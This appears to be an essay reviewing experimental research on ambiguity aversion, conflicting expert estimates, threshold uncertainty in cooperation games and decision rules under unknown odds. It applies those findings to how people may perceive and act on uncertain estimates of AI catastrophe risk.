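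Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding that the price gap between known and unknown chances disappears when people price the bets separately. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found a larger gap when people priced the bets together, as the comparative ignorance hypothesis predicts, but some gap remained when they priced them separately. Dolan and Jones (2004), in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, had 93 people value bets with a range of likelihoods and found no support for the hypothesis.

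In *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005) asked 97 Carnegie Mellon University students a similar pricing question about a ticket that paid $55. Students whose first question was about the known bag alone would pay $15.33 on average, and those whose first question was about the unknown bag alone would pay $5.42. With a slightly different questionnaire, the prices were $13.65 and $6.40. The gap persisted after the researchers removed students who gave inconsistent answers. However, they assigned whole classes to each version, so differences between the classes may explain part of the gap.

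Fox and Tversky had allowed for results like these, since someone who sees only the unknown bag may still think of a fifty-fifty bag, especially if they have met Ellsberg's problem before. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because an experimenter cannot see which comparisons people make in their heads. The safest reading is that a comparison widens the gap and that some people dislike unknown odds even without a comparison.

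The context of the message could therefore matter. The statement "Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe" might worry people more in an article that also gives the well-measured death rate from road accidents than it would alone. The size of the effect would presumably also depend on the audience. Arlo-Costa and Helzner cite an earlier finding by Heath and Tversky that people don't mind ambiguous bets on subjects they believe they know well, and few members of the public would claim to know advanced AI well.

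### Two studies that disagree

When the chance of a real hazard is unknown, the public usually hears differing estimates of it. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, studied how people interpret such estimates. They recruited 646 shoppers at a mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to imagine having to move to one of two areas. The areas differed only in the risk of a disease caused by pollution, and both were safer than where the shopper lived.

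For Area A, the shoppers read that two studies had given different figures. In one version, the studies put the risk of a non-fatal nerve disease at 110 and 240 cases per million people. Area B had a single, precise figure, which a computer program kept changing until the shopper thought the two areas were equally bad. That final figure is again the matching probability, this time for illness. Anyone who gave the two studies equal weight would answer 175.

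The average answer was 191, about 62% of the way from 110 to 240, so the group as a whole answered as if the higher study deserved 62% of the weight. When the two studies were closer together, at 150 and 200, the average was 178. The researchers concluded that people treat a more ambiguous risk as a worse one.

The average of 191 describes most of the shoppers poorly, though. The median was 180. Of the 58 people who saw these figures, 13 answered 240, as if they had seen only the higher study. The other 45 averaged about 177, so nearly all of the rise came from the 13. As with the small chance of a loss in the betting experiment, a minority reacted strongly while the rest stayed near neutral.

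The order of the studies also mattered. When another 29 people saw the same studies with the 240 first and the 110 second, the average fell to 170. Four of them answered 110 and only one answered 240. People gave more weight to whichever figure they read last, and this outweighed their tendency to treat a disputed risk as a worse one. Across both orders, the average is about 181, 6 above the midpoint. With groups this small, chance could easily produce a difference of 6, but it is much less likely to have produced the difference of 21 between the two orders. For the studies at 150 and 200, the average was about 178 whichever came first, which does suggest a slight fear of ambiguity.

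The last figure may count for more because it is fresher in the mind, or because people assumed that the second study was more recent, although the survey told them not to infer any order in time. Viscusi and colleagues then told other shoppers which study came later. With 110 first and 240 later, the average rose to 197 and 23 of 94 people answered 240. With 240 first and 110 later, it dropped to 159 and 18 of 74 people answered 110. About a quarter of each group therefore gave the newer study's figure, as if the older study no longer counted. Giving a newer study more weight is sensible if its methods are better, but nobody had told the shoppers that they were.

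The researchers also tested whether people fear the width of a range or only its upper end. They told everyone that studies of the risk of terminal lymph cancer averaged 130 cases per million. For one group the studies ranged from 105 to 135 and for another from 125 to 155, so both ranges were 30 wide. The first group's average answer was 130, so the study that found 105 did not reassure them much. The second group's average answer was significantly higher, which suggests that people were reacting to how far above the average the risk might be.

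Published estimates of AI catastrophe are lopsided in the same way. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' estimates reached much further above their median than below it. If people treat these estimates as the shoppers treated the cancer studies, they will settle on a figure above the median. They would probably settle on a higher figure if a journalist ended with a high estimate than with a low one.

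### Does it matter who gives the high estimate?

When experts disagree, a listener may have good reason to trust one more than another. A company that pollutes the air, for example, has an interest in playing down the harm, so it is reasonable to give more weight to a government's higher estimate. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, tested whether trust alone explains how people react to disagreement between experts.

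They again asked people to compare two areas, this time for cancer risk from air pollution. Area 1 had two differing estimates, either both from the polluting industry's scientists, both from government scientists, or one from each. Participants learned nothing about the studies' quality or date. The areas were imaginary, which Viscusi explains kept people from relying on their existing beliefs about their own neighbourhood.

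People gave disproportionate weight to the higher estimate whatever its source, particularly when the experts disagreed, so trust in the source cannot be the only cause. Smokers gave the high figure less weight than non-smokers did. That may be because people who have accepted one large risk worry less about others, or because smokers have more practice at discounting warnings, but the survey data cannot be used to tell which.

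If the pollution result applies to AI, many readers who see an estimate of 10% beside much lower ones will give more weight to the 10%, whoever gives it. Repeating the lower figures may not change this, and readers who know that AI companies sell the technology will have a reason to discount low estimates from those companies.

### When people already have an opinion

The shoppers knew only what the researchers told them about Area A, but people who hear about climate change or AI may already have a view. Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, studied how conflicting forecasts combine with a person's initial view.

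Cameron asked 608 economics students to forecast the average annual temperature in their region for the decade from 2011 to 2020. They gave a best guess, a high guess and a low guess. They then broke a seal in the questionnaire and saw two more forecasts, one labelled as coming from government scientists and one from environmental groups. She varied these forecasts between students in 16 combinations. Finally, the students revised their own forecasts.

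The students' revised forecasts were roughly weighted averages of their own first guess and the two outside forecasts. The more the outside forecasts disagreed, the more weight students gave to their own first guess. In a simplified version of Cameron's model, each outside forecast has a weight of 1, and the student's own guess has a weight of 1 plus half the gap in degrees between the outside forecasts (the half is an invented value). If a student guesses 64°F and both outside forecasts are 66°F, all three have equal weight and the revised guess is 65.3°F. If the outside forecasts are instead 64°F and 68°F, their average is still 66°F, but the student's own guess has three-fifths of the total weight and the revised guess is 64.8°F.

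Cameron also tested for "alarmist learning", a term from Viscusi's work for reacting to outside information as if it deserved more than its full weight, and found none on average. This is compatible with the finding that people favour the higher estimate. Someone who gives 70% of the weight to the higher of two forecasts and 30% to the lower favours the higher one, but the weights still add up to 100%. Cameron estimated how much weight students gave to each source, regardless of which was higher, so a moderate tilt towards the higher forecast would not have shown up as alarmist learning.

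The two bodies of evidence suggest that the effect of expert disagreement depends on what listeners already believe. Someone with no view of AI risk who hears 1% from one expert and 40% from another may move towards the 40%. Someone who already thinks the danger is fanciful or overwhelming may decide that the experts cancel each other out and keep their view. Cameron saw that people who want to obscure an issue could exploit this by targeting the groups in which disagreement has the largest effect.

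She acknowledged that hers was a convenience sample, and a regional temperature is something people have experienced all their lives. Nobody has similar experience with the chance of losing control of an AI system, so people's first guesses about it may be easier to change. Women gave the outside forecasts more weight than men did, and students who considered themselves well informed about the environment generally gave them less, so a single average would be misleading even among students. Her students, like the shoppers, heard from sources that each gave a figure, and people may respond differently to experts who jointly admit that they do not know.

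### From small bets and local cancers to a global loss

These studies differ from the AI case most obviously in what people could lose. Kocher and colleagues' participants could lose only the €20 that the researchers had just given them. The nerve-disease risk of 240 cases per million is about 1 in 4,200 for each resident, and the rest of the world would survive even if the worst estimate were true. The 63% who took the unknown bag therefore don't show that most people are relaxed about unknown risks of extinction. People may bet playfully with €20 they have just been given and still want to avoid any gamble with everyone's lives. But nobody can run the experiment with real stakes, and answers about imaginary ones may not reveal what people would do.

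People who can learn from repeated choices may have a good reason to prefer unknown odds, but that reason disappears when the outcome is irreversible. Viscusi and colleagues point out that a person who can play repeatedly should often prefer a slot machine with unknown odds. Suppose one machine pays out on 50% of plays and another on either 20% or 80%, with both rates equally likely. For a single play the two machines are equally good. Over hundreds of plays the unknown machine is better, because the player can try it for a while and switch to the 50% machine if it turns out to be the 20% one. That strategy wins on nearly 65% of plays on average. Researchers can learn about AI in a similar way from tests and minor accidents, but only if the lessons come before the disaster, because nobody could learn from an extinction and then choose differently.

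The shoppers could pick Area B, whose risk was precise, but governments deciding about AI have no such alternative. Building very capable systems carries an unknown chance of catastrophe, and holding back also has unknown effects, such as delayed medical treatments or a rival country going ahead. When both options are ambiguous, a dislike of ambiguity does not favour either. AI also offers gains, and the evidence from bets that combine gains and losses is mixed. When participants had even chances of winning or losing €10, 34% took the unknown bag. When they had a 10% chance of winning €10 and a 90% chance of losing it, 67% did. Matching probabilities agreed with these choices for the second bet but showed little aversion to ambiguity for the first.

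The shoppers' two studies differed by a factor of about two, while many of the AI researchers' estimates in the December 2024 survey differed by a factor of 25 or more. Viscusi's results suggest that a wider gap makes people more fearful, and Cameron's suggest that it makes them ignore the experts. Neither experiment tested a gap nearly as large as the one among AI researchers, so we can only guess which effect would be stronger. The experiments also measured how bad people judged a risk to be, and people can judge a risk to be worse without becoming more willing to act on it.

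Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks*, note that estimating a low probability precisely requires a large sample, which is a particular problem for novel risks. To be 95% confident that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a researcher needs about 30,000 trials without one. People could therefore learn from experience that risks without good statistics are often rare. That is a fair inference for familiar hazards, since a disease that doctors have seldom seen in a large population probably is uncommon. But AI far more capable than humans lacks statistics because nobody has built it, so a listener who applies the same rule to it would be wrong to take "we have no data" as a sign that the danger is small.

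## When does "nobody knows" become a reason to wait?

Someone who assumes that an unknown danger is small has an obvious reason to put off dealing with it. Lewandowsky and Ballard (2014) think uncertainty is a reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but they note in *When, not if* that politicians and the public frequently cite it as a reason to delay. Uncertainty can also hold back people who take a danger seriously, especially if they can avert it only by acting together.

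### Paying to avert a shared loss

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, and could buy ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Each student also had a separate €20, which could not be spent on chips, to cover any losses. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

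When students knew all this, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when the students were unsure only of the size of the loss, which they knew would be between €10 and €20. Groups did much worse when they did not know how many chips they needed. A computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after they had bought their chips, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. These groups bought 77 chips on average. Nine of the ten bought fewer than 100, and the other bought 107 and still lost. Groups that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss did about as badly.

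The students still cared about the loss. They proposed an average target of 166 chips when the threshold was uncertain, compared with 152 when they knew it. But under uncertainty they pledged about 16 chips each and bought about 8, and 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known.

The prices explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have bought 135 chips. The tenth can buy 15 chips for €6 and spare everyone the loss. Leaving out the last chip would save €1 and cost €15, so the student has no temptation to cheat. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays each student. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the chip is worth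 €2 to the whole group. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each person does better by leaving the expense to others, but everyone ends up worse off when all do so. Each student would have gone home with €30 if everyone had bought all 20 chips, and with €20 if everyone had bought only the ten cheap ones.

By the same arithmetic, a selfish student should buy the expensive chips only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with narrower ranges. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups bought enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it was between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss. The share of students who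 kept their pledges was 80% with the narrower range and 55% with the wider one. Slightly better information therefore made a large difference when the range was close to 16 chips wide, but it would have made almost none to a group facing a range of 100 to 200.

Governments and companies would be in a similar position if they agreed that AI could become too capable to control but didn't know at what level of capability that would happen. Each would bear all the losses from holding back without knowing whether its own restraint made any difference. However, the students all accepted that the loss was real and that buying chips would prevent it, whereas people disagree about whether the danger from AI is real and whether restraint would prevent it. Free-riding would also be less of a problem if one company were far ahead of the rest, because its decision alone could determine the outcome.

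Barrett and Dannenberg would rather change countries' incentives than wait for scientists to find the threshold, since much of the uncertainty about the climate may be impossible to remove. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out of it, so a country can gain by joining even if it does not know exactly how much damage the ozone layer can take.

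### When the odds are unknown too

The students in those games did not know the threshold, but they knew that every value in the range was equally likely. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) added a version in which players were not told the odds, which is closer to "nobody knows". Their 180 students played in groups of six. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

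Some groups knew the threshold was €120. Others knew it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For the rest, a participant who did not know the purpose of the task decided how many of 52 balls would stand for each of the 13 values, and a volunteer participant drew one ball at the end to set the threshold. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds in advance.

| What players knew | Average paid by a group | Lowest and highest | Groups that paid at least €100 |
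|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | €121.20 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| The odds of each threshold | €101.40 | €58 and €122 | 6 of 10 |
| Only the possible thresholds | €83.00 | €26 and €118 | 4 of 10 |

Not all of this decline was a failure to act. Paying into the fund left players with less money to protect, so a group that knew only the odds did best on average by paying €100, which gave it a 46% chance of avoiding the loss. The groups with known odds paid almost exactly that amount.

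The further drop when the odds were unknown is weak evidence that unknown odds are worse for cooperation than known odds. With only ten groups in each version and such large differences between groups, chance alone would produce a gap of €18 about one time in eight. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other experiments disagree about whether unknown odds are worse. There is much better evidence that an uncertain threshold reduces cooperation.

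Some groups did well without knowing the odds, and how much they paid in the first round made a large difference. The group that paid €26 in total had paid €6 in the first round, while the group that reached €118 had paid €14. The targets that players proposed before the first round were a much poorer guide to what their group would pay. Of the players who did not know the odds, 40% later said they had paid less than they planned because others paid little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold. Early payments seem to reassure people that others will do their share, which proposals cannot do when everyone knows they cost nothing.

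*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether better information would help groups that had started out uncertain. In the study, 240 people in Australia played nearly the same game in dollars. Some groups began with a possible range of $0 to $240 and learned halfway through that it had narrowed.

Groups that heard nothing new paid $101 on average. Groups that learned the threshold was between $84 and $156 paid $109, which was not reliably more. Groups that learned it was between $108 and $132 paid $124, slightly more than the $119 paid by groups that had known from the start that it was exactly $120. Seven of the ten groups with the narrowest range paid at least $120, compared with three of the ten that heard nothing new, but with so few groups this difference could be due to chance.

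Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which participants cooperated more when a threshold was uncertain than when there was none. If that holds outside the laboratory, a warning about a danger whose trigger point is unknown may be less effective than a precise warning but more effective than no warning.

### Reading a range to suit oneself

The players in these games had no prior opinion about the thresholds. People often already have an opinion about a real danger, and a range leaves them room to fit the new information to it. Viscusi's shoppers tended to rate a disputed risk as slightly worse than a precise one, but such averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes a test by Johnson and Slovic in which people read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely give cancer to one person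 in a million, but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. About half thought the highest figure was correct, and the other half disagreed.

Dieckmann and colleagues examined where such differences come from in *Seeing what you want to see*. In two studies, they gave people numerical ranges, including one for the predicted rise in the world's average temperature, without saying which values were more likely. They then asked how likely people thought the different values were. People who accepted climate change more readily tended to see the middle or higher values as most likely. People who accepted it less tended to see all the values as equally likely or the lower ones as more likely. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for reasoning ability and skill with numbers.

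If an expert says that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is between 1% and 20%, two listeners can accept that range and still arrive at different estimates. One, already worried, assumes that the likelihood of each value rises steadily from the bottom of the range to the top, which gives an average of about 14%. The other thinks the danger far-fetched and assumes that the likelihood falls steadily instead, which gives an average of about 7%. Each can think that the expert agrees with them.

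Dieckmann and colleagues found that explaining the correct reading reduced the effect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that a graph showing the correct distribution eliminated it in one instance. Drawing such a graph requires knowing which values in the range are more likely. AI researchers who give a range because they don't know this can't draw one, but they can tell listeners that they don't know and warn them not to assume that the truth is near the end they prefer.

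### How the speaker words it

Speakers as well as listeners can give more weight to one end of a range. In *Framing Climate Uncertainty*, Kause, Townsend and Gaissmaier (2019) showed 512 Americans a forecast for winter rain and snow in London. It gave an 8 in 10 chance that precipitation would increase by between 3% and 33%, with 15% the most likely. Participants chose how to describe the upper end to a friend who was deciding whether to vote for flood defences. They could say that precipitation "could have increased by as much as" the top figure or that it was "very unlikely to have increased more than" that figure.

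Participants who thought the effects of climate change were more severe were more likely to choose "as much as". In a second study with 385 people, those who heard the "as much as" wording thought the change was more severe than those who heard the other wording. Neither wording is false, so a speaker can convey their attitude to a forecast without misstating a number. For AI risk, "the chance could be as high as 20%" and "the chance is very unlikely to be more than 20%" could likewise both describe one expert's range.

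The wording of an uncertain forecast may also change what people intend to do about it. Morton, Rabinovich and colleagues tested this in two studies of climate messages, with 88 and 120 participants, summarised by TABLE (2011), a website that reports on research. Greater uncertainty weakened people's intention to behave in environmentally friendly ways when a message emphasised the losses that climate change might bring, but strengthened it when the message emphasised that those losses might not happen.

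The second study traced the difference to efficacy, people's sense that their own actions can affect the outcome. This is plausible, because uncertainty about whether a disaster will happen gives people a reason to doubt that their effort is needed, while uncertainty about whether it can be avoided suggests that their effort could still decide the outcome.

To apply this to AI, a speaker might say "we may well be able to prevent a catastrophe, though nobody knows how good the chances are" instead of "there may be a catastrophe, though nobody knows how likely". But the two studies were small and measured what people said they intended to do. The participants could also picture ways to help the environment themselves, such as using less energy, whereas most people have no equivalent way to make AI safer. Telling them that disaster may not happen could reassure them without leading them to act.

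Some people encourage doubt on purpose to delay action. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes lung cancer by funding research into other possible causes, publicising scientists who disagreed and calling for more study before anyone acted. They only had to convince people that the question was still open, not that cigarettes were safe. In a 1969 memo, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product". *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces the same tactic through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. The tactic works when people mistake "not yet certain" for "too early to act". The tobacco companies had to exaggerate the uncertainty, because the evidence against smoking was already strong. The uncertainty about AI catastrophe is real, so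 an AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could describe it accurately and still present it as a reason not to regulate.

### Does more uncertainty mean more danger?

Lewandowsky and Ballard's view that uncertainty is a reason to act is based on evidence that greater scientific uncertainty increases the risk from climate change. In a simple version of the argument, damage grows faster than severity, for example as its square. An event certain to have a severity of 5 then does 25 units of damage. If the severity is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the average severity is still 5, but the damage is either 4 or 64, which averages 34. The average rises because the severe case adds more damage than the mild case removes. If the severity is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the average damage is 50.

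This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that uncertainty about a danger automatically makes it less serious. But the figure of 34 assumes that 2 and 8 are equally likely. If the severe case had a 20% chance, the average damage would be 16, and if it had a 60% chance, the average would be 40. The average is above 25 only if that chance is above 35%. Someone with no idea of the odds cannot tell whether it is, so they cannot use this argument to show that uncertainty makes things worse.

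The argument also depends on damage continuing to grow with severity. Damage from extinction has a ceiling, because an event cannot kill more people than there are. Suppose an event of severity 5 already kills everyone, so damage never exceeds 25. An even chance of severity 2 or 8 then gives a damage of 4 or 25, which averages 14.5. This is less than the 25 from a certain severity of 5, because there is a chance of escape. Uncertainty therefore tends to raise expected damage for people who otherwise expect to stay well short of catastrophe, and to lower it for those who otherwise expect catastrophe.

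Uncertainty about a probability does not by itself raise the expected loss. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is 100. If the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the expected loss is still 100. People who say the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown may be right to worry, but they need a different argument to show that not knowing it makes the danger greater.

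### Choosing without odds

Decision theorists have rules for people who cannot attach odds to outcomes. Under the worst-case rule, a person chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Savage proposed the regret rule, which uses regret instead of loss. An option's regret in a given situation is how much more it loses than the best option for that situation, and a person following the rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

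Suppose a precaution brings a loss of 10 whether or not a danger is real, while waiting brings no loss if there is no danger and a loss of 100 if there is. The worst-case rule favours the precaution because its largest possible loss is 10, against 100 for waiting. The regret rule, which counts the extra loss compared with the better choice, also favours the precaution. The regret is 10 for taking the precaution when there is no danger, and 100 − 10, or 90, for waiting when there is.

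The result changes if the precaution could lead to a much larger loss. The loss might be 120 when there is no danger, because the precaution also prevents people from enjoying something safe and valuable. The table compares each version of the precaution with waiting.

| Option | Cost if there is no danger | Cost if the danger is real | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap precaution | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
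| Expensive precaution | 120 | 10 | 120 | 120 |
| Waiting | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Someone choosing between the expensive precaution and waiting should wait under either rule. The odds were equally unknown in both cases and the costs determined the choice, so "nobody knows the odds" cannot by itself be a reason to wait or to act.

Both rules ignore any evidence about likelihood, which is a serious weakness. They favour the cheap precaution even if everyone agrees that the danger has a one in a million chance of being real, when the average loss from waiting would be only 0.0001. Someone willing to use probabilities would take the cheap precaution if the chance of danger were above 10%, and the expensive one only if it were above about 57%. As with the minister's safety test, people who disagree about the probability can still agree on what to do if their estimates are on the same side of each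 threshold.

### Costly restrictions on AI

The argument over restricting AI often depends on which of these tables applies. Supporters of a restriction tend to think that an unnecessary pause or safety test would do little harm, because the world would still get the new technology, only somewhat later. Opponents tend to think that a restriction would do a lot of harm if AI is safe, because people would lose years of medical treatments and economic growth for nothing. Someone who thinks a restriction could lead to a loss of 120 can reject it without believing that the danger is small.

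But a cost of 120 against a catastrophe of 100 means that the restriction could do more harm than the catastrophe. That is believable for a limited disaster, but hard to believe for human extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of a million, both rules favour almost any restriction that would prevent it. They would also favour expensive precautions against any other extinction story, however far-fetched. To avoid this, people have to decide which possibilities are too implausible to consider, and that is a judgement about likelihood. Someone who says that no probability is defensible, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for public policy, still needs a way to make that decision.

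A restriction might also fail to prevent the catastrophe, for example because a rival country builds the dangerous system anyway. Suppose a precaution costs 10 but may not work. In the worst case, the world pays 10 and still suffers the loss of 100, for a total of 110, against 100 for waiting, so the worst-case rule now favors waiting. The largest regret from taking the precaution is still only 10, against 90 for waiting, so the regret rule still favors the precaution. Someone following either rule can take the danger seriously, but the first refuses to pay for something that might be useless, while the second does not want to discover too late that it would have worked. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would probably raise the risk, the precaution could even cause the loss it was meant to prevent.

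Waiting can be the best choice when people will learn something in the meantime. Suppose a test next year will reveal whether the danger is real, nothing can go wrong before then, and the precaution will still work afterwards at the same cost. Someone who waits loses nothing if there is no danger and 10 if there is, so waiting is never worse than taking the precaution now. But if the catastrophe could happen before the test result, waiting could still lead to a loss of 100.

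Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a climate tipping point may be misleading or come so late that little can be done. Nobody knows whether AI would give better warning. People who propose to wait should therefore say what evidence they are waiting for, why they expect it to arrive before the danger does, and what they would do if it never came.

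## Does it matter whether experts admit ignorance or disagree with each other?

People who cannot judge the evidence on AI themselves have to rely on what experts say, and experts can be uncertain in different ways. Two researchers might both put the chance of a catastrophe between 1% and 20%, or one might say 1% and the other 20%. The midpoint is 10.5% in both cases, but many people react differently to a range that experts share than to a disagreement between them.

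### Conflict aversion

Conflict aversion is a preference for vague sources that agree over precise sources that contradict each other. For example, you might rather hear two witnesses both say that a car was blue or green than hear one say blue and the other green, although both pairs leave you with the same two colours. The psychologist Michael Smithson proposed the idea and tested it in three studies. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports that people generally preferred the vague but agreeing messages, even though they had no reason to believe one source more than the other, and that they thought the conflicting sources less credible. However, their preferences split almost evenly when the outcome was bad, as an AI catastrophe would be.

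The preference may also depend on seeing the two kinds of uncertainty together. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) describes an experiment in which people could take a certain $5 or gamble on winning up to $120. Some gambles came with conflicting information, such as one source giving a 25% chance of winning and another giving 75%, while others came with a range of 25% to 75%. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, which seems to report the same research, found that people treated the two kinds of gamble alike when the alternative was a certain $5. But when they chose between a conflicting gamble and a vague one with the same numbers, they overwhelmingly preferred the vague one.

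This resembles Fox and Tversky's finding that people dislike an unknown chance more when they see it beside a known one. Few people hear a range that experts agree on and an expert dispute about AI side by side, so the experiment suggests that they might treat either one simply as uncertainty. But the gambles offered only gains, and an AI catastrophe would be a loss.

Experts can also appear to disagree when they don't. In a later study of 395 adults, Smithson's *Conflict and Ambiguity* found that people saw conflict between two ranges even when one lay inside the other and both had the same midpoint. If one AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 15% and another at 8% to 12%, the public may think they disagree, even though both ranges centre on 10% and the second researcher is only more confident.

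### How insurers priced a disagreement

Insurers have to price uncertainty and know how to work with probabilities. Laure Cabantous had earlier found conflict aversion among French actuaries. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) then asked 80 people in American insurance companies, about two-thirds of them actuaries, to price cover against house fires, floods and hurricanes. Any damage would cost the insurer $100,000 per home. Two risk-modelling firms had estimated the annual chance of damage. Either both firms said 1%, both said between 0.5% and 2%, or one said 0.5% and the other said 2%.

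The table shows the average price for one year of cover, excluding administrative costs. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high prices.

| Hazard | Both firms said 1% | Both said 0.5% to 2% | One said 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
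| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Overall, the insurers charged 4.5% more when the firms disagreed than when they shared a range, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They also charged more for disagreement about floods and hurricanes, but those differences were not statistically significant either. For fires, they charged 8.3% less when the firms disagreed, a difference that just reached statistical significance.

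Both kinds of uncertainty raised the price by 25% or more compared with a known 1% risk. Cabantous and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity aversion, but a simpler explanation is that insurers averaged the two estimates. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which raises the expected claim from $1,000 to $1,250. When the risk was known, insurers charged about 28% above the expected claim. The same margin on $1,250 gives $1,600, almost exactly what they charged for the shared range. The researchers checked whether averaging explained the result and still found a surcharge, but they put the average claim at $1,125 instead of $1,250.

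Disagreement had a clearer effect on what the insurers thought of the modelling firms, at least for fires. When the firms disagreed about fires, 44% of insurers agreed that at least one firm had not done its work well, compared with 17% when the firms gave the same range and 15% when both said 1%. All the insurers thought the firms competent when both said 1%, but 79% did when they gave the same range and 60% when they disagreed.

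Disagreement about floods and hurricanes did not reliably damage the firms' reputations. For hurricanes, 52% of insurers found it unusual when two firms both said 1%, and 32% found it unusual when both gave the same range. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so this difference could be due to chance. But Cabantous and colleagues' explanation makes sense. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they expect competent firms to agree, whereas hurricane forecasts depend on the choice of climate model.

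AI catastrophe is more like the hurricanes, since there are no claims records for it. People who know how little evidence there is may therefore forgive experts for disagreeing and distrust a precise consensus. But people who assume that scientists can calculate the risk of AI the way they calculate the risk of a house fire may take disagreement as a sign that some of them are incompetent.

### An expert who sounds certain

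People can also be less worried when experts disagree than when they give the same range. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine that they might lose €1,000 and had advice from two experts. The students chose between this gamble and various certain losses so that the researchers could estimate which certain loss they thought was equally bad.

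When both experts put the chance of the loss at 10%, the students considered the risk as bad as a certain loss of €146. When both said the chance was between 0% and 20%, the figure rose to €221. When one said 0% and the other said 20%, it fell to €102, which is the opposite of conflict aversion.

Baillon and colleagues think the students gave extra weight to the expert who was certain. They estimated each student's matching probability, the known chance that the student would find as bad as the experts' advice. For the shared range it averaged 19%, close to the top of the range. For the disagreement it averaged 6%, as if students gave about 70% of the weight to the expert who said 0%. At midpoints of 30%, 50% and 70%, where neither expert was certain, responses did not differ reliably between the two kinds of uncertainty.

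A second experiment, with students in Rotterdam, replicated only part of this result. The shared range again seemed worse to them than the disagreement, with a matching probability of 16%. But the matching probability for the disagreement was close to 10%, so they gave no extra weight to the expert who said 0%. There was better evidence of a pull towards certainty when the students stated how likely they thought the loss was. When one expert said 80% and the other said 100%, the students' average answer was 91%, slightly but reliably above the midpoint. The losses in both experiments were imaginary, because the researchers thought it ethically questionable to make students lose their own money.

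Viscusi's shoppers gave extra weight to the higher of two pollution estimates, while the students in Paris favoured the lower of theirs. The shoppers' lower estimate still implied some danger, whereas one of the students' experts ruled the loss out. Someone who hears one expert put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% and another rule it out might therefore be reassured, but might lean towards the 20% if the second expert said 1%. Baillon and colleagues warn that experts can gain influence by pretending to be certain. In a public argument about AI, this would favour people who call catastrophe impossible or inevitable over those who admit to doubts.

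### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts may avoid admitting uncertainty for fear of losing people's trust. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 publications with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants. In each experiment, some people read a scientific message that included uncertainty and others read one that did not. Gustafson and Rice sorted the uncertainty into four types: disagreement, numerical ranges or probabilities, gaps in knowledge, and the possibility that future research might change the conclusion.

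By their count, disagreement among experts had negative effects in 17 publications and positive effects in none. Expressing uncertainty in numbers had positive effects in seven and negative effects in none. Admitting a gap in knowledge had positive effects in six and negative effects in seven. Only four publications tested reminding people that findings might change, and the results were mixed. Many of the experiments were small, and none was about AI.

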